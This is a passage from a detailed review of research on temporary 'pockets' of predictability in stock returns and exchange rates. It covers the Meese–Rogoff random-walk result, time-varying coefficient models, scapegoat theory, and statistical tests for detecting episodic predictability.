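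Whether these costs are realistic depends on what the investor trades. Cakici and colleagues estimate that trading the shares can cost more than 0.30% per trade, while trading index futures or exchange-traded funds costs less than 0.05%. At 0.02%, the average in the last row would still have earned an alpha of about 3.6% after 1990, so costs don't necessarily eliminate the gains for a modern investor who trades futures. Neither instrument existed for most of the years before 1990, so the returns from those years overstate what anyone could have earned.

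Another way to judge the strategies is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average excess return divided by its standard deviation. From 1990 to 2016, an investor who bought and held the whole market had a Sharpe ratio of 0.43. With costs of 0.05%, the strategies based on single predictors had ratios between 0.35 and 0.50, and none was significantly better than the market's.

### Data after 2016

These results all use returns that end in 2016. Messore's *Daily Returns Predictability* (2025), a master's thesis at the University of Gothenburg, extends the data to 2024 and compares three versions of the method. The original two-sided version finds a few long, strong pockets, while the one-sided version finds more, shorter ones, with accuracy and alphas closer to those of the prevailing mean. Shrinking the forecasts recovers some of the lost performance, but the pockets are typically weaker than the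 two-sided ones.

The thesis supports the replicators on the size of the error and Farmer and colleagues on the value of shrinkage. Messore calls the gains from shrinkage modest, though, which is less favourable than Farmer and colleagues' description. The thesis doesn't provide a separate test on new data, because the eight extra years are part of a sample of almost a century. Messore leaves the behaviour of pockets after 2016 to later research.

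Adämmer, Lehmann and Schüssler came closest to such a test with daily forecasts that ran to 2021. They found no predictability from economic signals after 1999, but they used a different method. Others have applied the idea outside US stocks. IDEAS, an index of economics research, lists a 2025 article by Dairui Dong, Xia Hua and Binxu Wang on short-term pockets in China.

The cleanest test would apply the March 2024 settings, unchanged, to US returns since 2017, but it would take many years to produce a clear result. The Treasury bill strategy's alpha of 5.48% had a t-statistic of 4.01 over 63 years. Even if that alpha were entirely real and continued at the same rate, the expected t-statistic after eight years of new data would be only about 1.4, below the 5% threshold of 1.645.

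## Exchange rates: models that beat the random walk in some periods only

Exchange rates are the last of the three cases that Koop and Korobilis cite for short-lived predictors, and the one where economists have struggled longest to find any predictor at all. In theory, a currency's value depends on its country's money supply, output, prices and interest rates relative to those of other countries. Economists call these variables fundamentals.

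### The Meese–Rogoff result

The main industrial countries let their currencies float in March 1973. Ten years later, Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested the three leading models of how floating rates are set. All three are versions of one equation:

s = a₀ + a₁(m − m\*) + a₂(y − y\*) + a₃(r − r\*) + a₄(π − π\*) + a₅TB + a₆TB\* + u

Here s is the logarithm of the dollar price of a foreign currency, m the log money supply, y log real income, r the short-term interest rate, π expected long-run inflation, TB the cumulated trade balance and u the error. Asterisks mark foreign variables. The Frenkel–Bilson model assumes prices adjust freely, so that a currency always buys the same basket of goods at home and abroad (purchasing power parity). It sets a₄, a₅ and a₆ to zero. The Dornbusch–Frankel model lets prices adjust slowly and keeps the inflation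 term. The Hooper–Morton model keeps all the terms, because it lets trade imbalances shift the long-run exchange rate.

Meese and Rogoff used monthly data up to June 1981 for the dollar against the pound, the mark, the yen and a trade-weighted average of currencies. They estimated each model on data up to November 1976, forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead, then added a month of data and repeated the process. They also gave the models a large advantage by using the actual future values of the money supply and interest rates, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

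The random walk forecast did as well as any of the models at every horizon, even though the models' equation had fitted reasonably well in-sample. It also did as well as the forward rate (the price agreed today for currency delivered later) and a range of purely statistical methods, including one that weighted past observations by powers of 0.95, a forgetting factor.

The evaluation period had room for only four twelve-month forecasts that do not overlap, and the first estimates used 45 months of data for as many as seven coefficients, so poor estimates could explain the failure. Meese and Rogoff examined this in a companion chapter, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), by taking coefficients from theory and earlier research instead of estimating them. The models still failed to beat the random walk at horizons up to a year, but at two years or more the random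 walk no longer consistently had the smallest errors. They also suggested that the coefficients might be unstable, a possibility that much of the later research follows up.

### Why a correct model might still forecast badly

Charles Engel and Kenneth West argued in 2005 that exchange rates could be almost unpredictable even if fundamentals determined them completely. As Byrne, Korobilis and Ribeiro (2014), in the draft of *Exchange Rate Predictability in a Changing World*, explain, the argument treats a currency as an asset whose price depends on expected future fundamentals:

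sₜ = (1 − b) × (fₜ + b·Eₜfₜ₊₁ + b²·Eₜfₜ₊₂ + …)

Here f is the fundamental, Eₜ is the expectation at date t, and b is the discount factor, a number slightly below one. Suppose that growth in f has some momentum, so that half of this period's growth carries over into the next. With b = 0.95, working through the sum gives

Δsₜ₊₁ = 0.048 × Δfₜ + 1.90 × (news about f at t + 1)

Traders have already priced in the momentum in the economic fundamental f, so news causes almost all of the exchange rate's next movement. Past growth in f accounts for less than 0.1% of the variance of exchange rate changes, even though f is the only thing that moves the exchange rate in this model. That share approaches zero as the discount factor b approaches one.

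This explains why forecasting is hard, but it does not fully explain why the models that Meese and Rogoff tested forecast poorly, because those forecasts were made using the realised fundamentals, which already included the news.

### Results that depend on the period

Signs soon appeared that the result depended on the years studied. In *Was it Real* (1985), Meese and Rogoff extended their data to 1984 and found that the dollar models did somewhat less badly in the Reagan years than before.

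Barbara Rossi reviewed three decades of this research in a 2013 survey for the *Journal of Economic Literature*. Rossi concluded there, and again in VoxEU's *Are exchange rates predictable*, that whether exchange rates are predictable depends on the predictor, the horizon, the sample period, the model and the way of evaluating forecasts. Simple linear models with few coefficients to estimate succeeded most often. The best predictors were net foreign assets (what a country owns abroad minus what it owes) and Taylor rules, which describe how central banks set interest rates. The random walk without a trend was the hardest benchmark to beat.

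Byrne and colleagues cite a possible pocket from Rossi's survey. Money and output helped to forecast monthly changes in the yen–dollar rate around 2006–08, but not before or after, and these variables never helped for the yen at longer horizons. In general, Taylor rules did better at short horizons, and money and output did better at long ones. Rossi also found that letting coefficients change over time had not helped much to beat the random walk.

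Chance would produce a pattern like the yen's if researchers examined many currencies, predictors and horizons. Other studies show how easily the results change. Kenneth Rogoff and Vania Stavrakeva found in 2008 that favourable results for Taylor rules could change when they moved the forecast period. Ince, Molodtsova and Papell (2016), in *Taylor rule deviations and out-of-sample exchange rate predictability*, found strong evidence for one type of Taylor rule model and much weaker evidence for purchasing power parity and monetary models. Byrne and colleagues, using different data and methods, found purchasing power parity the most dependable model.

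### Taylor rules with changing coefficients

A Taylor rule says that a central bank raises its interest rate when inflation is above target or when output is above its sustainable level. Subtracting one country's rule from another's gives the interest rate gap that the two central banks' behaviour implies. Byrne, Korobilis and Ribeiro (2016), in *Exchange rate predictability in a changing world*, used this gap to forecast exchange rates. Central banks change how they respond to the economy, most obviously after the 2008 crisis, so the method lets coefficients change at two stages:

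zₜ = φ₁ₜ(πₜ − πₜ\*) + φ₂ₜ(yₜ − yₜ\*) + φ₃ₜqₜ

sₜ₊ₕ − sₜ = β₀ₜ + β₁ₜzₜ + εₜ₊ₕ

In the first equation, π is inflation, y is the output gap and q is the real exchange rate, which is the exchange rate adjusted for price levels. The second equation uses z, the result, to forecast the change in the exchange rate over the next h quarters. All the coefficients follow random walks. One variant lets each country have its own coefficients on inflation and output.

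Byrne and colleagues also tried three older predictors, each the gap between the current exchange rate and the value implied by a theory. Purchasing power parity derives that value from relative price levels, the monetary model from money and output, and interest parity from interest rates, on the idea that a higher interest rate should compensate for an expected fall in the currency.

The data are quarterly and cover 17 currencies against the dollar from 1973 to early 2013. The table gives results from the 2014 draft for forecasts one year ahead. Each cell shows the median ratio of the model's root mean squared error to the random walk's and, in brackets, the number of currencies for which the model was more accurate.

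| Predictor, changing coefficients | 1995–98, 17 currencies | 1999–2013, 10 currencies | 2007–13, 10 currencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor rule, same coefficients in both countries | 0.99 (9) | 1.03 (2) | 1.00 (5) |
| Taylor rule, own coefficients for each country | 1.04 (8) | 1.04 (3) | 0.99 (7) |
| Monetary model | 0.92 (13) | 1.09 (1) | 1.05 (2) |
| Purchasing power parity | 0.94 (10) | 0.97 (7) | 0.92 (8) |
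| Interest parity | 0.98 (10) | 1.03 (1) | 1.01 (4) |

The monetary model had the sharpest reversal. Its median ratio for two-year-ahead forecasts was 0.70 in 1995–98 and 1.22 in 1999–2013. The Taylor rule with separate coefficients beat the random walk for seven of ten currencies from 2007, but for only three over 1999–2013, so it must have done badly between 1999 and 2006. Purchasing power parity helped a little in all three periods.

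Counting the currencies a model predicted successfully overstates the evidence. All the rates are against the dollar, so a single large move in the dollar affects them all. In 1995–98, most of the European currencies were also tied closely to the mark, so the 13 successes out of 17 may amount to only a few independent ones. The period from 2007 contains only six non-overlapping years. Of the seven Taylor rule successes in those years, only two were statistically significant at the 10% level.

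Changing coefficients did not always help either. Byrne and colleagues compared them with a panel regression, which pools all the currencies to estimate constant coefficients. For the monetary model one year ahead in 1995–98, the median ratio was 0.79 with the panel and 0.92 with changing coefficients. The ranking was reversed for the pound after 2007, when the Taylor rule three years ahead had a ratio of 0.72 with changing coefficients and 1.09 with constant ones.

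The published abstract reports that the method beats the random walk for up to seven of ten currencies in the crisis period, compared with eight in the draft. It also reports stronger results when each country has its own coefficients.

### Which predictor, and how fast its coefficient moves

Byrne and colleagues fixed the predictor in advance in their 2016 paper. In their paper on the sources of uncertainty, the one Koop and Korobilis cite, they let the data choose both the predictor and the speed of change. They used monthly data from 1977 to 2013 for the Australian dollar, Canadian dollar, pound, yen, Norwegian krone, Swedish krona, Swiss franc and euro (the mark before 1999).

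Five of the eight predictors are versions of those already described: two Taylor rules with fixed coefficients, the monetary model, purchasing power parity and interest parity. The other three are factors, which summarise the common movements of the eight exchange rates themselves. Each model contains a constant and one predictor, and uses one of six forgetting factors between 0.90 and 1.00, which gives 48 models. At 0.90, an observation from two years ago counts only 8% as much as the latest one, so the estimates are in effect based on less than a year of data.

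The forecaster can average all 48 models, weighted by past accuracy, or use only the one with the highest weight. The table shows the error ratios against the random walk, averaged over the eight currencies.

| Method | 1 month | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All speeds, average of models | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| All speeds, highest-weighted model | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Constant coefficients, average of models | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
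| Constant coefficients, highest-weighted model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

One month ahead, no model beats the random walk, which is consistent with Meese and Rogoff's result. At longer horizons, the models with changing coefficients appear to do far better. The highest-weighted model beat the random walk for all eight currencies at both three and twelve months. Byrne and colleagues simulated the test's critical values to account for their search over many predictors. Against these values, the improvement was significant at the 10% level for four currencies at three months and five at twelve.

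Single predictors were much less reliable. With changing coefficients, the monetary model had a twelve-month ratio of 0.71 for the pound and 1.48 for the Norwegian krone. The symmetric Taylor rule had a ratio of 0.74 for the Swiss franc and 1.26 for the pound.

#### Are the twelve-month gains too large?

A ratio of 0.75 means that the squared error is 44% smaller than the random walk's. That is a surprisingly large improvement, since most exchange rate models fail to beat the random walk, and one of the paper's robustness checks gives a reason to doubt it.

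In this check, Byrne and colleagues made the coefficients shrink towards zero each month, as Dangl and Halling had done for stocks. In the most extreme version, a coefficient keeps only 20% of its value from one month to the next, so nearly all of it is gone within two months. The model's forecast for the next year should therefore be close to no change, and its error ratio close to 1.00. Yet it beat the random walk at twelve months for all eight currencies, by 2% to 4%. When coefficients kept half their value, the gains were 8% to 12% at twelve months, again for every currency, and 4% to 8% at three months. There was no gain at one month.

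Overlapping data could produce this pattern. The twelve-month change ending in February shares eleven months with the change ending in January. Suppose the program updates its coefficients with the January change and then forecasts the February one. It would be using data from eleven of the twelve months it is forecasting, although the February forecast should have been made a year earlier. Even a model that quickly discounts old data would gain from this at twelve months. The gain would be smaller at three months, where neighbouring changes share two months out of three, and zero at one month, where they share none. Models with fast-changing coefficients would gain most, because they give the latest observation the most weight.

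Byrne and colleagues state that each forecast uses only data available at the time, and the ratios alone cannot disprove this. Real momentum in exchange rates is another possible explanation, but it would be odd for it to be nearly equally strong in eight currencies and not appear in the one-month forecasts. Only a check of the code, like the one that exposed the error in the stock market study, could settle the question. Until then, the paper's most reliable results are the one-month forecasts, which show no predictability.

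#### Brief relevance or drifting coefficients?

Even taken at face value, the paper does not show that predictors are short-lived. Byrne and colleagues plot the leading predictors for four currencies. For each currency, at most three predictors ever led at a given horizon, and the leading predictor rarely changed. For the euro one month ahead, one of the Taylor rules led throughout. Twelve months ahead, after some early swings, a factor led until December 2004 and purchasing power parity led from then on. These spells last a decade or so.

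The size of the coefficients changed quickly. For forecasts twelve months ahead, forgetting factors between 0.90 and 0.96 had the most support in the data. For the yen, the best-supported value was 0.92 until 2003 and 0.94 afterwards, equivalent to effective windows of about 12 and 17 months. For forecasts one month ahead, the best-supported speed of coefficient change kept shifting. Byrne and colleagues think that uncertainty about this speed, together with errors in estimating the coefficients, explains the failure at that horizon. Uncertainty about which predictor to use mattered little.

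A coefficient that changes this fast may well reach zero and stay there for a while, in which case the variable would matter only in pockets. The paper doesn't report how the coefficients moved over time, so readers can't tell whether this happened. The leading model also changes slowly because the weights never discount old successes, as in Dangl and Halling's study of stock returns. Byrne and colleagues also applied a fluctuation test, which compares two forecasts over a moving window. Twelve months ahead, the models with changing coefficients beat the random walk in every window, while those with constant coefficients did so only in some. If the twelve-month results are sound, the pockets in this study appear only when the coefficients are held constant.

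The 2016 paper has better evidence that forecasting variables matter only briefly, since the monetary model succeeded in one period and failed in the next. But its three windows were chosen in advance and are too coarse to show when a pocket of predictability began or ended.

### The scapegoat theory

Philippe Bacchetta and Eric van Wincoop proposed in 2004 that the link between fundamentals and exchange rates could be unstable because of how traders learn. Traders see the exchange rate and the published fundamentals, but not everything that moves the rate, such as a large investor selling a currency for private reasons. They are also unsure how much each fundamental matters. When the rate moves for a hidden reason, they blame a fundamental that happens to be far from its normal level, which becomes the scapegoat. They then react more strongly to news about it, so its actual influence on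 the exchange rate grows for a time.

This can happen without any irrationality. In a simplified version, the exchange rate is

s = β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + b

where f₁ and f₂ are two fundamentals, measured as distances from their normal levels, and b is the hidden influence. A trader who applies the rules of probability will revise the estimate of each coefficient by

change in βᵢ = v × fᵢ × surprise / [v(f₁² + f₂²) + σ²]

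Here the surprise is the part of s that the trader did not expect, v is the variance of the trader's beliefs about each coefficient, and σ² is the variance of b. Suppose that f₁ is 2, f₂ is 0.5, v is 0.04 and σ² is 1, and that the hidden influence causes a surprise of 1.5. The trader raises the weight on f₁ by about 0.10 and the weight on f₂ by about 0.03. If both weights started at 0.5, f₁ now looks more important than f₂, although its true coefficient has not changed. If f₁ had been at its normal level, the surprise would not have changed its weight.

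Unlike a random-walk coefficient, this mechanism predicts which variable will gain weight: one that is unusually high or low when the exchange rate moves unexpectedly. It also predicts that the extra weight will fade as traders see more data. This resembles a pocket of predictability, but it concerns how the exchange rate responds to news about the fundamental in the same month, so forecasting next month's rate would still require forecasting the news.

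Marcel Fratzscher, Dagfinn Rime, Lucio Sarno and Gabriele Zinna tested the idea in *The Scapegoat Theory of Exchange Rates* (2015). They took the weights from surveys that asked market participants how important each fundamental was at the time, instead of inferring the weights from exchange rates. To measure the hidden influence, they used order flow, the balance of buying and selling orders for a currency. For 12 currencies, models that combined the survey weights with order flow explained a large part of monthly movements and often got their direction right.

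The survey weights come from outside the exchange rate data, so they are good support for the idea that attention shifts from one variable to another. The results are weaker evidence that the scapegoats themselves move exchange rates. Order flow measures trading in the same month and is likely to be closely related to the price whatever traders think about fundamentals. Survey answers may also follow the exchange rate, as people explain what has just happened. Scapegoat theory predicts this, but if it happens, the answers would not have helped much in forecasting.

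### Can unstable coefficients explain the Meese–Rogoff result?

Bacchetta, van Wincoop and Beutler (2010) argued in *Can Parameter Instability Explain the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle?* that changing coefficients do not explain why exchange rate models fail to beat the random walk. They built a model in which the coefficients on fundamentals change over time, calibrated it to actual exchange rates and fundamentals, and repeated the Meese–Rogoff test on data it generated. Changing coefficients either made little difference to forecast accuracy or improved it. The researchers attributed the failure to estimating coefficients on small samples.

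A little algebra shows why instability alone is not enough. Suppose that the change in the exchange rate is βₜx + ε, where x has a variance of one and βₜ varies around an average of β̄ with variance V. A forecaster who uses the average coefficient makes these average squared errors, compared with the random walk:

random walk: β̄² + V + σ²

average coefficient: V + σ²

Instability in the coefficient adds V to the mean squared forecast errors of both the model and the random walk. The model keeps its advantage of β̄² however much the coefficient varies, so it should not lose to the random walk.

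Even a correct model can forecast worse than a random walk when the forecaster has to estimate the average coefficient, β̄. Estimating one coefficient from n observations adds roughly (V + σ²)/n to the expected squared error. If β̄ is 0.5 and V + σ² is 20, the model's advantage before estimation is 0.25. With 45 months of data, as in the first forecasts that Meese and Rogoff made, estimation adds about 0.44, which is more than that advantage. The model would do even worse with six or seven coefficients to estimate.

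The algebra assumes that the coefficient's past average is a good guide to its future. Domenico Giannone made a related objection in a 2010 reply. According to Byrne and colleagues, he agreed that estimation error matters but found that instability matters too. As the sample grows, forecasts first improve because the estimates become more precise, then get worse because the oldest data describe a relationship that no longer holds. Byrne and colleagues found the improvement in their own data but not the later deterioration.

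A forecaster faces the same difficulty under both views. V is also what the forecaster could gain by following the coefficient as it moves, but this requires a short window, which brings back the estimation error.

### The dollar since 2007

For most of the period since Meese and Rogoff, economists described exchange rates as disconnected from fundamentals. In *Exchange Rate Reconnect*, Andrew Lilley, Matteo Maggiori, Brent Neiman and Jesse Schreger found that some connections appeared after the 2007 financial crisis. American purchases of foreign bonds, which had been unrelated to the dollar before 2007, began to move closely with it. Several measures of investors' appetite for risk began to move with the dollar at about the same time, and the dollar tended to rise when investors became nervous. Lilley and co-authors link this to the dollar's growing role as a safe haven, the currency that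 investors buy in a crisis.

In *Exchange Rate Models Are Better than You Think* (2024), Charles Engel and Steve Pak Yeung Wu model the dollar's value against other major currencies using real interest rates, expected inflation, the US trade balance, and measures of global risk and of demand for safe, easily traded assets. The model fits well in this century but fitted badly from the 1970s to the 1990s. They attribute the improvement to better monetary policy, arguing that exchange rates had less room to move on self-fulfilling expectations once central banks aimed credibly at low inflation.

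The two accounts differ on timing. Lilley and co-authors describe a change around 2007, which is consistent with a crisis that altered investors' behaviour. Engel and Wu find that the fit improved almost steadily over the decades, as gradual improvements in policy would predict. The two explanations are hard to separate because their variables overlap and the period includes the 2008 crisis and the pandemic, when risk measures moved sharply. Byrne and colleagues had a similar problem, since much of their evidence for changing coefficients came from observations around 2008.

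These studies mainly explain exchange rate movements with events of the same month or quarter, which is much easier than forecasting them. If changes in a risk measure account for 30% of the variance of the dollar's monthly changes, and a forecaster can predict 2% of the variance of next month's change in risk, then the forecaster can predict only 0.6% of the variance of the dollar's change next month through that measure. Lilley and co-authors also report some explanatory power out-of-sample. But an out-of-sample test of the Meese–Rogoff kind uses the realised values of the explanatory variables, so success in it would not have let an investor forecast the dollar. The finding still matters because the models of the 1970s failed that easier test.

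The link between the dollar and risk broke down in 2025. On 2 April, the US government announced tariffs on imports from most of the world. Share prices fell sharply and the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility often used to measure risk, rose to its highest level since the pandemic. In earlier episodes since 2007 the dollar had usually risen, but this time it fell, even though yields on long-term US government bonds rose, which normally supports a currency. The dollar lost more than 10% against a basket of major currencies in the first half of 2025, its worst first half since 1973.

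One episode does not establish that the relationship has ended. The shock came from US policy, and investors may treat such a shock differently from a crisis that starts elsewhere. The dollar's value may also depend on how investors see US assets, which the usual risk measures capture only when the trouble is global. In either case, a forecaster who correctly predicted the jump in the VIX that April and applied the relationship of the previous 18 years would have predicted the wrong direction for the dollar.

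## Statistical tests for temporary predictability

Suppose an economist splits a sample into forty separate windows and tests a worthless predictor in each at the 5% level. The chance of finding at least one false pocket is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, and the expected number is two. The Bonferroni correction lowers the chance of any false pocket to 5% by testing each window at the 0.125% level (0.05/40), which raises the threshold for the t-statistic from 1.96 to about 3.23.

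The correction for testing many windows is too strict when the windows overlap, because neighbouring windows contain nearly the same data. *Extensions to IVX Methods of Inference for Return Predictability* (Demetrescu, Georgiev and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2017 study in which Pavlidis and co-authors applied the correction to rolling tests for currency bubbles. They noted that the test was probably highly conservative, meaning that it would miss many real effects. Newer tests instead calculate how large the largest statistic across all windows would be by chance.

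Real pockets are also hard to detect. With one predictor and a window known in advance, the expected t-statistic is roughly

t ≈ √(n × R²)

where n is the number of observations in the window. A year of daily returns with an R² of 0.4% gives an expected t-statistic of about 1. Reaching 2 takes about 1,000 trading days, or four years, and even then the test finds the pocket only about half the time, because the actual t-statistic falls below its expected value as often as above it.

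The table shows how long a pocket must last to have a 50% chance of being detected. The last column estimates what the pocket would be worth to an investor who knew about it, using a rule of thumb that Welch and Goyal quote, R² divided by a risk aversion of 3.

| Daily R² in the pocket | Years needed, one known window | Years needed, forty windows searched | Value to an investor, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
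| 0.1% | 16 | 41 | 8 |
| 0.4% | 4.0 | 10 | 34 |
| 1% | 1.6 | 4.1 | 84 |
| 4% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 337 |

A search over forty windows would have a 50% chance of finding a one-year pocket only if the pocket were worth more than 300% a year, which is implausible. Because the search would usually miss a one-year pocket of plausible size, a very brief pocket that passes the test is more likely to be false than its p-value suggests.

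### Comparing forecasts window by window

The Diebold–Mariano test divides the average difference between two forecasts' squared errors over the whole sample by its standard error. Suppose that, over 200 quarters, a model beats the benchmark in 60, loses to it by the same margin in another 60, and matches it in the rest. The average difference is zero, so the test does not reject equal accuracy.

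Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, proposed the fluctuation test for such cases. Its null hypothesis is that the two forecasts are equally accurate at every date. The statistic for date s uses a window of k periods centred on that date:

Flₛ = (sum of squared error differences in the window) / (σ̂ × √k)

Here σ̂ is the standard deviation of the differences over the whole sample, adjusted for correlation between neighbouring periods. The test uses the largest absolute value of Fl over all dates. Its critical values depend on the length of the window and come from simulations of Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. If neither forecast were better, the running total of the differences would resemble Brownian motion. For a window covering 30% of the sample, the 5% critical value is 3.01.

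In the example, 60 quarters are 30% of the sample. If the model's advantage in the good years is half a standard deviation per quarter, the expected value of Fl for those years is 0.5 × √60, or about 3.9. The fluctuation test would probably detect this advantage, which does not show up in the average.

Giacomini and Rossi applied the test to monetary models of exchange rates, with the random walk as the benchmark. Exchange rates suit the method because it works best when economic relationships change slowly. Byrne and colleagues later used the same test on their own exchange rate models. Giacomini and Rossi also proposed a test for a one-time reversal, where one forecast is better up to some date and the other is better afterwards.

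A significant result may favour the benchmark over the model. Giacomini and Rossi's null hypothesis is about the forecasts as actually made, including the noise from estimating coefficients. A model with a worthless predictor is therefore slightly worse than the benchmark at every date, and Fl may be large and negative. Including this noise is an advantage for a forecaster, because a model can pass the Clark–West test even when using it would have increased the errors. But the centred window uses data from after each date, so the test describes a model's past performance and does not identify a pocket in real time.

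#### Why not test the coefficients?

Many studies test for breaks in a predictor's coefficient. Rossi (2022) advises against using these tests to judge forecasts, because breaks are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for forecasting performance to change. One reason is that predictability also depends on how much the predictor varies. If a coefficient stays at 0.5 while the predictor's variance falls from 1 to 0.04, and the error variance stays at 1, R² falls from 20% to 1%. This could happen when interest rates barely move for several years, even if their effect on the economy stays the same. Conversely, a break in the average return can worsen forecasts from the model and the prevailing mean equally, leaving their relative accuracy unchanged.

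Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, apply break tests to the differences in squared errors instead of the coefficients. This answers Rossi's objection, but a test for a change in the average difference would not detect a model that beats the benchmark by the same margin throughout, so a researcher would also need to test the level of the difference.

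Casini designed a test for shorter episodes. Its null hypothesis is that a single model's forecast losses follow a smooth path over time. The statistic compares average losses in short blocks of data and takes the largest deviation. Its critical values come from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest value in a long series behaves. Casini cites the interest premium on corporate bonds as a case of instability. Simon Gilchrist and Egon Zakrajšek found in 2012 that their measure of this premium predicted economic activity better in 1985–2010 than over the full sample from 1973. Later studies described the predictive ability of such premiums as unstable and somewhat episodic.

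#### The length of the estimation window

A forecaster who re-estimates a model on recent data must choose how much data to use. Researchers who try several window lengths and report the best one are running another search. With three independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 14%. Forecasts from two-year and three-year windows share much of their data, so the actual chance is lower, but still above 5%.

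One solution is to run the accuracy test for every window length in a range fixed in advance, take the largest statistic, and compare it with critical values for that maximum. A significant result means that the model had predictive ability for at least one length. It does not show which length a forecaster should use next, because the best past length may have been best by luck.

### Searching for a coefficient other than zero

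In *Testing for episodic predictability in stock returns* (2020), Demetrescu, Georgiev and colleagues test whether a predictor's coefficient is zero at every date. They estimate the coefficient on many subsamples and base the test on the largest squared t-statistic. The 5% threshold for this maximum is higher than 3.84, the threshold for a single known subsample.

The Stambaugh bias distorts ordinary t-statistics for slow-moving predictors. To avoid it, Demetrescu and colleagues estimate the predictor's coefficient using two instruments, which are variables that stand in for the predictor. One is a filtered version of the predictor that returns to its average faster. The other is a sine curve over time, which cannot be related to shocks to returns. In large samples, the estimate automatically relies on whichever instrument suits the predictor.

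They search the sample in four ways:

- forward, with subsamples that all start at the first observation and end at successively later dates
- backward, with subsamples that all end at the last observation
- rolling, with subsamples of one fixed length
- double-recursive, with every subsample above a minimum length

A search over more subsamples can find more kinds of pockets but needs a higher threshold for significance. A wild bootstrap provides this threshold. It keeps the predictor's actual history and multiplies each return's deviation from the average by a random number, which breaks any link between the predictor and returns but preserves the timing of calm and volatile periods. The whole search is repeated on 999 such histories, and the p-value is the share of them in which the largest statistic exceeds the largest one in the actual data.

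In simulations with 250 observations, Demetrescu and colleagues placed a pocket in the first fifth of the sample. At one strength of predictability, the full-sample test detected it about half the time and the forward test about three quarters of the time. For a predictor that changes quickly, the figures were about 55% and more than 95%, respectively. False positive rates were mostly close to the intended 5%, but in the worst cases, when volatility fell halfway through the sample, the rolling and double-recursive tests found a pocket in a predictor with no predictive power 9% to 10% of the time.

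#### Results for US stocks since 1950

Demetrescu and colleagues applied the tests to 14 predictors of monthly US stock returns from January 1950 to December 2017. The table shows p-values for some of the predictors.

| Predictor | Full sample | Forward | Backward | Rolling | Double-recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend–price ratio | 0.492 | 0.006 | 0.182 | 0.287 | 0.194 |
| Dividend yield | 0.408 | 0.005 | 0.133 | 0.182 | 0.029 |
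| Treasury bill rate | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.029 |
| Term spread | 0.084 | 0.001 | 0.150 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| Inflation | 0.048 | 0.003 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.026 |
| Realised volatility | 0.114 | 0.313 | 0.167 | 0.698 | 0.278 |

The forward test found significant predictability for eight of the 14 predictors, whereas chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. Each p-value accounts for the search over dates but not over predictors. The Treasury bill rate, the term spread and inflation remain significant in the forward test after a Bonferroni correction for 14 predictors, which sets the threshold at 0.0036. This is fairly strong evidence that some variables predicted stock returns for part of the period.

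The evidence is concentrated in the early decades:

- For the dividend–price ratio, it peaked in the mid-1970s and disappeared from the 1980s.
- For the dividend yield, it lasted from the early 1970s to the early or mid-1990s.
- For the Treasury bill rate, it was strong from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s and began to return around the 2008 financial crisis.
- For the term spread, it was strong until the mid-1990s and fell sharply around the financial crisis.

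These dates are the ends of subsamples that all start in 1950. A peak in 1975 therefore means that the evidence was strongest over 1950 to 1975 as a whole, and the predictor may have worked in only some of those years. The backward test, whose subsamples all end in 2017, was significant only for the Treasury bill rate.

Demetrescu and colleagues set the shortest subsample at a quarter of the data, or 17 years. The pockets that Farmer and colleagues first reported lasted nine to 14 months on average, at most 7% of such a subsample. This difference may explain why none of Demetrescu and colleagues' tests detects predictability from realised volatility, although Farmer and colleagues found long pockets for realised variance. The tests are therefore evidence of long periods of predictability, mostly before the 1990s, but not evidence for or against short pockets.

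The 2020 tests cannot use a known direction of effect because of how their instruments work. The 2021 paper by the same team drops the sine curve and keeps only the filtered version of the predictor, which allows one-sided tests. These are more likely to find a pocket when theory predicts its sign, as it does for the dividend–price ratio.

### Detecting a pocket as it opens

Harvey, Leybourne and colleagues, in *Real-time detection of regimes of predictability in the US equity premium*, designed a test that a forecaster could run every month. They split the data into a training period, in which they assume the predictor does not work, and a monitoring period. In both periods, they calculate the t-statistic of the predictor's coefficient over windows of 15, 30 or 60 months.

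Their MAX rule signals a pocket when a t-statistic in the monitoring period exceeds the highest one in the training period. If nothing has changed, the highest t-statistic is equally likely to come from any window, so the chance of a false alarm is the monitoring period's share of all windows:

false positive rate = (E − T\* − m + 1) / (E − 2m + 1)

Here T\* is the last month of the training period, E is the last month of monitoring, and m is the window length. The rule needs no assumptions about how slowly the predictor moves or how closely its shocks are related to returns, because these affect both periods equally.

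A second rule, SEQ, counts how many months in a row the t-statistic stays above a threshold, usually the 90th percentile of its values in the training windows. It signals a pocket when the run is longer than any in the training period. In simulations, SEQ tended to do better than MAX when predictability was weak and had started well before monitoring began, and worse when predictability was strong or had only just started.

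The formula implies that even a long history allows only a short period of monitoring at a low false-alarm rate. Harvey and colleagues used data from December 1974 and began monitoring in January 2000. With 30-month windows, the chance of a false alarm is about 10% by February 2002, 20% by the end of 2004 and 44% by the end of 2015. To keep it below 5%, a forecaster would have to stop monitoring after 12 months, even with more than 22 years of training data.

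#### What the rules found after 2000

Harvey and colleagues monitored ten economic predictors and ten technical indicators, which are trading signals based on past prices and volumes. The table shows three pockets that the MAX rule detected with 30-month windows.

| Predictor | Detected | Estimated pocket | False positive rate at detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend–price ratio | February 2001 | September 1998 to March 2001 | 5.5% |
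| Long-term interest rate | April 2003 | November 2000 to November 2004 | 14% |
| Short-term interest rate | March 2011 | October 2008 to March 2011 | 36% |

Across the three window lengths, MAX detected at least one pocket for eight of the ten economic predictors and all ten technical indicators. Harvey and colleagues conclude that returns were predictable in short episodes that investors could have identified at the time.

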